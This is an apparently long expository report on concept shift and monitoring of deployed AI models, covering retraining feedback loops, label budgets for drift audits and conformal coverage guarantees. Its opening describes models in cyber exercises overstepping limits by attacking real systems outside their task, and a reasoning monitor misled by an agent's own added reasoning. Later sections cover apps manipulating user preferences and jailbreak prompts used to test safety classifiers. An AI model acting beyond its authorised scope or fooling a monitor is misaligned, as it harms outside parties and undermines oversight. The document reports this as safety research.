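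Hidden context explains at most part of the model's behavior, because the model could largely see the relevant circumstance but did not act on it as it should have. Anthropic tested this by replaying the run from just before the model committed to its plan, with added evidence that the internet was real. The model then said that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent, as before. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of replays.

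The model's own earlier actions may be part of the reason, since they remain in its context. Anthropic replayed the model's work with an inserted reminder to attack only the systems named in the task. The model stopped at once in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read. When three more turns of its own activity followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40 percent.

The other incidents had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional one. It lacked information about whether anyone had authorised the attack, and it was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it recognised a real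 company's name, but this may have been luck, because in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show how often they would attack a real system. Anthropic also found that a monitor designed to read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning the agent had added to the monitor's input led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

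### Retraining on data that the model has changed

A deployed model can also change the data on which its developer later retrains and tests it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. The same applicant's chance of default can therefore depend on which model the bank uses, which is a concept shift caused by the model. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) treats such changes as a kind of concept drift.

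Ordinary theory assumes that the data come from one distribution, D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. They assume that deploying the same model again would produce the same distribution. Adding the model to the input could therefore restore the fixed-conditional premise. But data collected under the old model don't show how people respond to the new one, so the overlap condition fails.

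The effect of repeated retraining is easiest to see with a single number. Suppose a podcast platform predicts how many thousand people will listen to a programme and promotes it in proportion to the prediction. On average, the audience is

10 + 0.5 × prediction

If the platform minimises squared error, each retraining sets the prediction to the average audience in the latest data. Starting from a prediction of 0, retraining gives 10, then 15, then 17.5. The table compares this with a stronger effect, in which each predicted listener adds 1.2 real ones.

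| Round | Prediction, coefficient 0.5 | Average audience | Prediction, coefficient 1.2 | Average audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 22 |
| 3 | 15 | 17.5 | 22 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 36.4 | 53.7 |

With a coefficient of 0.5, the predictions approach 20, because a prediction of 20 produces an average audience of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. The distance from 20 halves in each round. With a coefficient of 1.2, the gap between prediction and audience grows by a fifth in each round, from 10 to 12 to 14.4, so the predictions diverge, at least until the platform runs out of people to reach. With a coefficient of exactly 1, the predictions rise by 10 in each round.

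A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces, as the prediction of 20 is here. Retraining then leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ / β

ε limits how far the distribution can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The minimum curvature of the loss, γ, measures how firmly the data determine the best model, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For squared error in the podcast example, γ and β are equal, so the threshold is 1, and ε is the coefficient, 0.5 or 1.2. The theorem requires γ to be positive, which it generally isn't for neural networks, so the theorem does not guarantee that retraining a language model will converge.

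Some problems have no stable model. For example, a navigation app might predict the chance of a traffic jam on a road. If the prediction is at least 50 percent, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. Otherwise they all take it and cause a jam. Retraining then alternates between predicting a jam and predicting a clear road, and is wrong every time. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) studies choosing at random among several models as a solution. In this example, the app could choose with equal probability between a prediction of 50 percent and one just below it. The road would be jammed half the time, and no single prediction would do noticeably better on the resulting data.

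### Stable models and optimal models

A performatively optimal model has the lowest error of all models when each is judged on the data it produces. In the podcast example, the prediction of 20 is both stable and optimal, provided that promotion doesn't make audiences more variable. Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends on the prediction to show that stable and optimal models can differ.

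Suppose a music app predicts the chance that a listener will finish a song, and a higher prediction makes the listener more likely to finish it. The true chance is 60 percent plus a fifth of the predicted chance.

| Model | Predicted chance | True chance after the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates, but its average error is lower because it makes listeners more predictable. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise points out that the optimal model need not be the best one for the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close when the loss is well behaved and the data depend only weakly on the model.

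Neither kind of model is necessarily good for the people it affects. A bank's model could get a perfect accuracy score for predicting defaults even if the bank's interest rates caused many of them.

### Feedback loops and changed preferences

Language models can enter feedback loops without any retraining. In 2024, Pan and colleagues simulated a model that wrote social media posts, then used data on which ones got the most engagement to write new ones. The posts became more engaging and more toxic. The model's weights stayed the same, but its earlier outputs and their results became part of its next input. Anthropic's reminder experiment is newer evidence that an agent's own history can affect its behaviour in this way, although that loop involved no audience.

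An agent's actions can also change what people want. In a standard decision problem, one fixed reward function assigns a value to each action in each state. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) introduces a model in which a person's reward function can change and the AI system can influence it. The same action with the same result may then be good by the person's earlier preferences and bad by their later ones.

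Consider a news app whose user rates long analyses 6 out of 10 and angry video clips 3. After a month of seeing only clips, the user would rate clips 9 and analyses 2. If the app shows analyses all year, its monthly ratings add up to 72. If it shows clips, it gets 3 in the first month and 9 in each of the next 11, a total of 102. An app that maximises its users' ratings will therefore choose clips and change the user's taste, even if nobody intended this. By the user's original taste, a year of clips is worth only 36.

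An app told to respect the original taste would also avoid changes that people welcome, such as when someone asks for help learning to enjoy classical music. The paper compares eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change and finds that each one either can allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. It also shows that existing alignment techniques may reward systems for questionable influence.

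This makes it harder to use new preference data as labels. If users rate clips highly in December, the developer could conclude that the correct response has changed and retrain the app to show more clips. To find out whether the app caused the change, the developer could randomly assign some users to a version that chooses articles differently, then compare their tastes with other users' tastes after a year. The developer would still have to decide whether the tastes of January or December should define the correct response.

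## Can a change in correct responses be detected, and how many fresh labels does it take?

Customers often ask a courier company's assistant, "Can I send a power bank by air?" In May the correct answer is yes. On 1 June the company either keeps its rules or bans power banks from its planes, and a ban would change the correct answer to no. Customers have not heard of any ban, so in both cases they send the same questions, and the assistant gives the same answers with the same confidence.

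A monitor that uses only these questions, answers and confidence scores cannot distinguish the two cases. If it raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the months when the rules stay the same, it also raises an alarm in 5 percent of the months when a ban begins, so it does no better than an alarm that goes off at random. Using a more sophisticated method, or 100 million questions instead of 100, would not help.

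The argument no longer applies once the logs contain something that depends on the correct answer. For example, customers whose power banks come back in the post will complain, and each complaint is a partial label. News of the ban might also lead more people to ask about power banks. That would be a clue, but a sale could cause the same increase.

### What unlabelled data can and cannot establish

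Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, consider a developer who knows the old joint distribution P(X, Y) and the new input distribution Q(X) perfectly. Their Proposition 1 states that the developer can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, leaves just one possible Q(Y|X). If two candidates remain, some answer to some input has a different probability of being correct under each, so a classifier that gives that answer can have a different accuracy under each.

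Covariate shift and label shift are assumptions that each leave only one candidate, but they can lead to different conclusions from the same data. The filter in the earlier example flags 90 percent of harmful posts and 5 percent of harmless ones, on a platform where 10 percent of posts are harmful. In a simplified version, every post is either suspicious or plain, and the filter flags all the suspicious ones and no others. Its error rate is 5.5 percent. Suspicious posts then rise from 13.5 to 22 percent of the total.

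| Assumption | What must have happened | New error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Harmful posts have risen from 10 to 20 percent | 6.0% |
| Covariate shift | Two thirds of suspicious posts are harmful, as before | 8.2% |
| None | Anything, including a new definition of harm | Unknown |

The unlabelled posts do not show which row is right. Garg and colleagues prove the same point with a more general example and conclude that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data under every kind of shift.

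Such methods can still be useful. One by Garg and colleagues uses old labelled data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of answers below it equals the error rate. It then estimates the new error rate as the share of new answers below the same threshold. On benchmarks with corrupted images, re-collected datasets and unfamiliar subgroups, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the ban on power banks would not change the assistant's confidence, so the estimate would stay the same.

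Guarding against an unseen change requires larger prediction sets, as the example of the two companies with identical records showed. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, examine what this protection requires when coverage must reach the target for each class separately. With a 90 percent target, a moderation model's sets would have to contain "remove" for 90 percent of the posts that deserve removal and "allow" for 90 percent of the rest.

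Suppose that 20 percent of posts are scams and another 20 percent offer tickets for resale, and that the platform may or may not have banned resale. If it has, resale posts make up half of the posts that deserve removal. Even a rule that includes "remove" in the label set of every scam must then include it for at least 80 percent of resale posts to reach 90 percent coverage. If the platform has not banned resale, the same rule gives at least 16 percent of all posts a label they do not need. Han and colleagues generalise this in their Proposition 2. Under fairly mild conditions, they construct two versions of the new data that look identical without labels, and prove that any rule that covers every class in both must produce needlessly large sets in one of them, even if it chooses sets at random.

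Neither result rules out a guarantee without fresh labels when the developer has good reason to believe that one conditional distribution has stayed the same. For chest X-rays during an outbreak, that reason may come from medical knowledge, but it cannot come from the unlabelled data.

### What input and score monitors detect

Many drift detectors that work without labels look for changes in P(X). According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), they assume that P(X) and P(Y|X) often change together. This is sometimes reasonable, since an event such as a change of prime minister can affect both the questions people ask and the correct answers. But the size of a change in inputs is a poor predictor of its effect on accuracy.

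Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, shows this with a model that predicts incomes from census data. The average inputs in Washington, D.C. and in South Dakota differ from those in California by similar amounts, but the error rate falls from 17.1 percent in California to 14.9 percent in Washington and rises to 27.8 percent in South Dakota.

For language models, Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor on four classifiers that score how likely a prompt is to be harmful. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with reference scores from the start of the stream, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov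 statistic

D = the largest value of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)| over all scores s

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. It raised an alarm when D passed a threshold that Leong had set using 50 streams without a shift.

The monitor detected the shift in 694 of 800 tests, or 86.8 percent. A test counted as a detection only if the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. The other 106 tests failed because of false alarms, not missed shifts. With the shorter window, detection took about 40 prompts on average.

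Leong stresses that these figures measure detection of a constructed change in scores, not of lost accuracy. The old prompts were harmless and the new ones mostly harmful, so even a classifier that recognised every harmful prompt would have set off the alarm. False alarms became 5.4 times as common on more varied harmless traffic unless the monitor was first recalibrated on similar traffic.

After an alarm, Leong's system tried to restore coverage with weighted conformal prediction. Like Lin and colleagues, Leong estimated the density ratios with a classifier on embeddings, and the system kept every weight between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four safety classifiers, old and new prompts were perfectly separable, so every old example received the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights leave the old examples' relative importance unchanged, so the effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which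 would normally suggest a mild shift.

Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers raised coverage for Llama Guard from 55.5 to 88.5 percent on prompts from public jailbreak collections. However, every calibration example was harmless and every new one counted as harmful, so this did not test covariate shift alone.

Monitors can also learn which changes to look for. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a betting game. At each step, an algorithm guesses how the data have changed and bets that the next item will fit the guess. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy should make money on average, so large winnings are evidence of a change. The method uses a calibration set to estimate what unchanged data look like, and 30 examples were enough to control false alarms in the experiments.

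One experiment ran a monitor on clinical notes that an AI system had drafted for rheumatologists, together with the doctors' edits. After a known model update, the monitor detected that doctors restructured the notes and removed unnecessary content less often. Because the edits are evidence of which drafts the doctors considered correct, a monitor like this could in principle also detect concept shift, for instance if doctors started deleting a phrase they used to accept.

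### Dividing a loss of accuracy between inputs and answers

Once a developer has some fresh labels and finds that accuracy has fallen, the next question is why. Cai and colleagues divide the loss into three parts. Their method uses a shared distribution, S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common both before and after deployment:

S(x) is proportional to P(x) Q(x) / [P(x) + Q(x)]

For example, the error rate of the company assistant described earlier rose from 3.6 to 30 percent when staff asked fewer expense questions and the company reversed half of the answers to those questions. The shared distribution contains 68 percent expense questions and 32 percent contract questions.

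| Step | Error rate | Change in points | Repair if the increase is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| From old to shared questions, with the old answers | 3.6 → 4.5% | +0.9 | Reweight the old examples |
| From old to new answers, on shared questions | 4.5 → 37.3% | +32.8 | Get fresh labels or add to the input |
| From shared to new questions, with the new answers | 37.3 → 30.0% | −7.3 | Collect examples of the newly common questions |

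The changes add up to the total rise of 26.4 points. The last one is negative because staff now ask fewer expense questions, which the assistant answers badly. Almost all the loss comes from the new answers, so reweighting would be the wrong fix.

Calculating the last two rows requires labels from deployment. Cai and colleagues designed the method for developers who have enough labels to evaluate a model but not to train a new one. The middle row measures any change in P(Y|X), so it can include label shift as well as concept shift. It also depends on which features describe the inputs, as the satellite experiment showed. It can also miss a concept shift that makes as many of the model's wrong answers correct as it makes correct answers wrong. Hinder and colleagues warn that a model's loss is only loosely connected to real drift.

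An average can also hide a large drop in performance for one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SHIFT that looks for such groups. The user first chooses how large a group and how large a drop would matter. SHIFT then tests whether a change in inputs or in P(Y|X) has caused such a drop in any group and, if so, which variables could explain it.

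In one study, a model trained to predict public health insurance coverage in Nebraska was 13.7 percentage points less accurate in Louisiana. SHIFT identified a group, about half of the Louisiana data, in which accuracy fell by 19.4 points. In another study, a model that predicted hospital readmissions lost 6.1 points at a different hospital. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits, and the researchers discovered that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently, a cause that new labels alone would not have revealed. After they corrected the extraction, the change in inputs no longer caused a significant loss in any group.

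### How often does the conditional distribution change?

The best evidence comes from tabular data, in which each example is a row of recorded facts. *Modeling and Exploiting Data Heterogeneity under Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examines 169 pairs of old and new settings in which a model had become significantly less accurate. A change in P(Y|X) was the main cause in 80 percent of them. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) expands the research to eight datasets and 172 pairs, and also finds that such changes are the most common kind. Algorithms designed to withstand distribution shift did no better than ordinary ones.

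Liu and colleagues expect fewer such changes in computer vision, because an image usually contains everything needed to label it. A photograph of a dog has the same correct label in every city. Tabular data often leave out something important. The average rent for a one-bedroom flat is $3,075 in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh, so a record that describes the flat but omits the city is not enough to determine the rent.

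Some language-model tasks resemble the photograph. A request to translate a paragraph usually contains most of what a judge needs to assess the answer, and a request to add numbers contains all of it. "Can I claim for my taxi home?" is more like the record without the city, since it omits the time and the company's policy. Even a long prompt, such as one containing a 50-page contract, may leave out the date on which someone will rely on the advice or the country whose law applies.

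In the PolicyShiftGuard benchmark, one moderation policy can permit an image that another prohibits, so the correct label can change even when the image doesn't. Stable labels in vision therefore depend on a fixed labelling rule as well as an image that contains all the information needed to label it.

We should not apply the 80 percent figure to language models, because it covers only pairs in which accuracy had already fallen and includes label shift wherever that changes P(Y|X). But the explanation for the figure does apply to them, so we should expect conditional shift to be common in tasks where the answer depends on an unstated date, place, person or rule.

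### Benchmarks and graders with an old answer key

A benchmark score depends on the questions, the model's answers and the answer key. If none of these changes, the score stays the same whatever happens in the world. The courier's assistant would get the same score on a test set from May before and after the ban.

Recent questions do not solve the problem if the standard for judging answers stays fixed. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They fine-tuned open models on prompts from one period, place or group of users, then tested them on prompts from another. For each test prompt, GPT-4o chose between the mismatched model's answer and that of a model fine-tuned on matching data. Across 192 settings, the mismatched models lost 73 percent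 of comparisons on average. When only the period differed, they lost 44 percent and won 37 percent.

Seegmiller and Preum define the shift they study as covariate shift, and their method could not have detected concept shift. The models learned from responses that OpenAI's models had given at the time, and the same version of the judge assessed every answer. If the correct response to a prompt had changed during the year, both models might have given the old response, and the judge might have preferred the better-worded version.

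A model can also be marked down for correct answers when the answer key is out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five popular factual benchmarks against information from the web. Of the questions whose answers can change over time, between 24 and 64 percent had an outdated answer in the key by July 2025. One key still listed China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. GPT-4o-mini gave an up-to-date answer that was marked wrong on 17 to 24 percent of these questions, depending on the benchmark. The true figures may differ somewhat, because human checkers found that the automated search for current answers was right only about 90 percent of the time.

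Human graders who apply an outdated policy cause the same problem. Suppose a policy revision reverses the correct answers to 10 percent of yes/no questions. One assistant follows the old policy with 95 percent accuracy on every kind of question, and another follows the new policy equally well.

| Assistant | Score from graders with the old policy | Score from graders with the new policy |
|---|---|---|
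| Follows the old policy | 95% | 86% |
| Follows the new policy | 86% | 95% |

Graders working from the old policy would advise the company to keep the wrong assistant. They might agree with one another almost perfectly, so high agreement would not reveal the mistake. A better check is to include some questions whose answers are known to have changed and see whether the graders notice.

### How many labels an audit needs

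Detecting a large increase in errors takes few fresh labels. When the company assistant's true error rate was 30 percent and the weighted estimate was 6 percent, a random sample of 100 freshly labeled questions would have contained about 30 errors instead of the expected 6. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.

Prediction sets with a guarantee for each class need more. Han and colleagues describe an audit that works whatever the difference between the old and the new data:

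1. For each class, collect deployment examples whose correct response belongs to that class.
2. Calculate how surprising the model finds each correct response, and sort these scores from low to high.
3. Take as the threshold the lowest score in the list that is high enough, with the chosen confidence, to cover 90 percent of the class.
4. If even the highest score is not safe enough, include the class in every prediction set.

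Step 4 keeps the guarantee valid with very few labels, but the sets are then of little use. The smallest number of labels per class that can give a usable threshold is

m = log(δ / 2K) / log(1 − α), rounded up

where K is the number of classes, α is the acceptable miss rate and δ is the acceptable chance that the audit fails. The formula follows from the worst case. The highest of m scores is too low only if all m examples come from the easiest 90 percent of the class, which has a probability of 0.9^m. With two classes and 95 percent confidence, the method allows each class a failure probability of 0.05 / 4, or 0.0125. Since 0.9^41 is 0.0133 and 0.9^42 is 0.0120, the audit needs at least 42 labels per class.

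With exactly 42 labels, the threshold is the highest of the 42 scores. On average it covers about 98 percent of the class instead of 90, so the sets are larger than necessary. Halving the error in the threshold takes about four times as many labels. In an experiment with 60 kinds of human action, Han and colleagues compared the audit with a method that used the same fresh labels but gave no such high-confidence guarantee. The audit's sets were 4.4 times as large as the other method's with 79 labels per class and 2.25 times as large with 149.

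To find 42 harmful posts, auditors have to label a random sample, because they can't tell which posts are harmful beforehand. If 1 percent of posts are harmful, they have to label about 4,200 on average. The number of labels an audit requires therefore depends heavily on how rare its rarest class is.

### Rare changes and targeted sampling

Most changes affect only a few of the inputs that a general-purpose model receives. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 has a new correct response. The chance that a random sample of n inputs includes at least one of them is

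1 − 0.999^n

which reaches 95 percent at about 3,000 labels. A service with 10 million requests a day would meanwhile receive 10,000 affected requests every day.

A developer may sample an affected input without recognising it. If the model already errs on 3.6 percent of inputs, a sample of 3,000 contains about 108 ordinary errors, and one more will not stand out. The developer would need more than 200,000 labels to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the overall error rate from 3.6 to 3.7 percent, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

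Relabeling old inputs is more efficient, because any difference between the old and new labels may point to a change in the correct response. Labelers are not perfectly consistent, though. If they label 2 percent of inputs differently the second time for no good reason, a sample of 3,000 produces about 60 differences to investigate, few if any of them real changes.

Knowing which topic is affected reduces the number of labels needed far more. If all the affected inputs concern one topic that makes up 2 percent of traffic, then 1 in 20 inputs on that topic has a new correct answer. A random sample of 59 inputs from the topic has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The developer might choose topics using policy announcements, news reports, user complaints or a probe for stale facts like the one described earlier.

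Targeted sampling can miss changes that nobody expected. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) therefore divides the labels for each period between exploitation, which is guided by earlier labels, and exploration of other inputs. A developer with 100 labels a week might reserve 30 for exploration. If the developer chose those inputs at random, it would take 100 weeks to collect the 3,000 labels needed for a good chance of including at least one input affected by a change that affects one in a thousand.

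A developer can also combine a few labels with a model's guesses about its own errors, an approach that *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies to monitoring. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average guessed error on all inputs + average of (true error − guessed error) on labelled inputs

If the guesses give an error rate of 6 percent for the company assistant and the labelled sample shows that this rate is 24 points too low, the corrected estimate is 30 percent. Good guesses make the estimate more precise. But after a policy change that the model has no information about, the guesses do not show which answers have become wrong, so they save few labels.

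### Waiting for labels

Even a developer with a generous budget has to wait for evidence. Let τ be the highest acceptable error rate and r the true rate after a change. If every input gets a label, Cao shows that the number needed before an alarm is roughly

log A / h(r), where h(r) = r log(r / τ) + (1 − r) log[(1 − r) / (1 − τ)]

The number A sets how rare false alarms must be. With a limit of 10 percent and A equal to 1,000, detecting a rise to 30 percent takes about 45 labels, while detecting a rise to 12 percent takes about 3,300.

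Labelling only some inputs adds another delay. If the developer labels one input in every 100, a change that occurs just after a labelled input goes unobserved for the next 99 inputs. Cao proves that no rule that uses only past labels to decide when to request new ones can avoid a delay of this order in the worst case.

A monitor that watches the inputs can avoid it by requesting labels as soon as the inputs look different. This works if the harmful change also alters the inputs, but not if only the correct responses change, as with the ban on power banks. In Cao's experiments, harmless changes in the inputs also led the monitor to request almost every label, so Cao lets inputs trigger labelling but allows only labels to trigger an alarm. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) earlier proposed a two-stage test for settings where labels are expensive, noting that detectors without labels are prone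 to false alarms.

A label can take years to become available, as when a bank waits to learn whether a borrower will repay a loan. *STUDD* (2021) notes that in many applications labels arrive late, only in part or never. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the labels needed to test for concept drift in medicine as costly and slow to obtain.

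When labels arrive late, the grader must judge each answer by the answer key that applied when the system gave it. Suppose a user asked on 19 July 2026 who the British prime minister was. "Keir Starmer" was correct then, but a grader who looks up the current prime minister two days later will mark it wrong. To find out whether the system is still reliable, the developer should ask it the question again and grade the new answer by the new key. The records therefore need the date of each answer as well as the date of each label.

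## Which guarantees survive when correct responses keep changing?

To guarantee anything about a system's future answers, a developer has to either assume a limit on how much or how quickly correct responses can change, or find out soon after each answer whether it was right. Labels that arrive late can show that past answers were wrong, but they don't support such a guarantee on their own.

| What replaces the fixed-conditional premise | What the developer can guarantee | When this is of little use |
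|---|---|---|
| A limit on the size of the change | A minimum coverage for any change within the limit | The possible change is as large as the acceptable miss rate |
| A limit on the speed of change | A low error for a model fitted to recent labels | A policy changes overnight |
| The correct response after every answer | The chosen coverage on average over a long run | Labels come late, or one mistake is a disaster |

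### How much coverage a change can cost

The company assistant now receives equal numbers of expense and contract questions, and the new policy has reversed half of the answers about expenses. That is 25 percent of all questions. Suppose weighted conformal prediction had given the assistant's prediction sets 90 percent coverage on this mix of questions under the old policy. Under the new one, coverage is at least 65 percent:

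1. Under the old policy, the sets missed the correct answer to at most 10 percent of all questions.
2. The sets can gain new misses only on the 25 percent of questions whose answers have changed.
3. Misses therefore rise to at most 35 percent.

The general rule uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. "The set contains the correct response" is an event, so coverage can fall by at most this distance. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) proves that coverage falls by exactly this distance in the worst case, so the distance alone cannot give a better bound. The actual loss may be smaller. If every set held one answer and the old misses were spread evenly, coverage would be 70 percent.

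Unlike importance weighting, this bound still applies when the new answer never occurred in the old data. But the distance must be estimated from fresh labels or assumed.

A developer can prepare for a change by making the prediction sets larger. If up to 5 percent of cases may change in any way, the developer can keep 90 percent coverage by calibrating for 95 percent. With 99 calibration examples, the threshold is the 95th lowest score instead of the 90th. Aolaritei and colleagues also allow the scores of the remaining cases to move by a small amount ε, which they add to the threshold. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same two adjustments for safe planning.

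This protection stops being useful once 10 percent of cases may change, because a 90 percent guarantee then requires sets that contain every possible response. The company's revision affected 25 percent of cases, so no useful threshold could have preserved the guarantee against every change of that size.

### Worst-case sets with a different measure of change

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, limit the change with an f-divergence, a family of measures based on how much more or less common each outcome becomes. One member is the chi-squared divergence. If the sets used to cover a share β of cases and the divergence is at most ρ, the new coverage is at least

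β − √(2ρβ(1 − β))

The paper prints this formula beside the function (t − 1)², but the formula follows from ½(t − 1)², which the paper uses elsewhere for the chi-squared divergence. The next table applies the formula to a 90 percent target and omits small corrections for the number of calibration examples.

| Largest divergence ρ | Lowest coverage of ordinary 90 percent sets | Level at which to calibrate to keep 90 percent |
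|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.8% | 93.5% |
| 0.05 | 80.5% | 96.1% |
| 0.10 | 76.6% | 97.3% |
| 1.00 | 47.6% | 99.5% |

The level in the last column never reaches 100 percent, so these sets can be smaller than those based on total variation, but they require a stronger assumption. A finite divergence rules out scores that could never have occurred in the old data.

The company's change was large on this scale. The assistant's error rate rose from 3.6 to 30 percent, which implies a divergence of at least 1, whereas Cauchois and colleagues protected against a divergence of 0.01 in one of their experiments. Calibrating at 99.5 percent would not have helped much either, because the threshold would have to admit most of the correct answers that the assistant had confidently rejected in the old data, so it would usually admit both "yes" and "no".

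The method did well on new test sets that other researchers had built for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures. Ordinary prediction sets covered 88 percent of the new CIFAR-10 images, against a target of 95 percent, and 80 percent of the new ImageNet images, against a target of 90 percent. The method's robust sets covered more of the images and were not much larger.

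However, the old and new test sets were meant to use the same labelling rules. Cauchois and colleagues also chose ρ by searching the old data for groups of inputs on which the model did badly. This shows how much coverage might fall if such inputs became more common, but not how many answers a future policy will reverse.

Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, reweight the old examples to correct for the change in inputs, which can be estimated from unlabelled data. They use a worst-case allowance only for the change in P(Y|X), so it doesn't also have to cover the change in inputs. In their simulations, the inputs shifted and large deviations in the response became 59 percent more common. Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction both fell short of 90 percent coverage, while the method of Cauchois and colleagues often gave infinitely long intervals. The combined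 method came very close to 90 percent when it was given the true size of the change in P(Y|X).

A developer will rarely know that size. Ai and Ren suggest estimating it from a small labelled sample, or publishing the prediction sets for a range of values. The range shows users how much larger the sets become as the assumed value increases, but someone still has to decide which value is realistic.

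### What recent methods for joint shifts hold fixed

Several newer methods allow both the inputs and the correct responses to change, but each keeps something else fixed.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) guarantees coverage, up to a sampling error, for overlapping groups that can depend on the label as well as the input, such as toxic comments that mention a religion. The guarantee also holds after a shift if the density ratio over inputs and labels belongs to a family the developer fixed beforehand. This could handle a rise in one kind of toxic comment, but like other weighting methods, it cannot handle an answer that never occurred in the old data.

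In *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction Under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) predict numerical quantities such as traffic. They split the possible loss of coverage into one part due to the inputs and another due to the relation between inputs and responses, then reduce the first by weighting and the second through training. On six datasets, they cut the gap between actual and target coverage to 3.2 percent, with prediction sets 37 percent smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. The test data mixed the training sources in unknown proportions. That condition might well suit new traffic, which can resemble a mixture of traffic from several known cities, but it does not fit a company's first rule on AI subscriptions, which is not a mixture of its old expense rules.

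*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) describes a method that needs no labels from deployment. The method calibrates on new images using the model's own predictions as labels, and replaces uncertain predictions with random labels to make the prediction sets larger. It assumes that each class stays as common as before and that its images change only to a limited extent, as when a camera becomes noisier.

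In one test with 100 classes and mild noise, the prediction sets covered the true label 93 percent of the time, well above the 80 percent target, but contained about 15 labels on average. Calibrating with true labels gave 80 percent coverage with about 6 labels per set. Calibrating with the model's own predictions would fail after a policy reversal, because the model would repeat the old answers and the calibration would treat them as correct.

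### Giving old examples less weight

If correct responses change gradually, recent labels are a better guide than old ones. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* gives a guarantee for conformal prediction with weights that the developer fixes in advance, for instance by age:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ

Here w̃ᵢ is old example i's share of the total weight. The distance dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of all the scores would change if example i and the new case swapped places. If the examples are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of example i and the new case. The weights must not depend on the data. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) notes that with data-dependent weights, the corresponding distances cannot be calculated from a single stream.

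Suppose each example gets r times the weight of the one after it, with r just below 1. If the distribution moves by at most ε per example, coverage falls by at most 2ε/(1 − r). If the distribution changed completely k examples ago and has been stable since, coverage falls by at most rᵏ. The table sets ε to one in a million.

| r | Approximate memory, in examples | Largest loss from gradual drift | Labels needed after a sudden change before the loss is at most 5 points |
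|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.02 points | 300 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.2 points | 3,000 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 2 points | 30,000 |

A short memory allows faster recovery, but the threshold fluctuates more because it depends on few examples. A short memory also doesn't help with the first questions after a policy revision, when all the labels predate the change.

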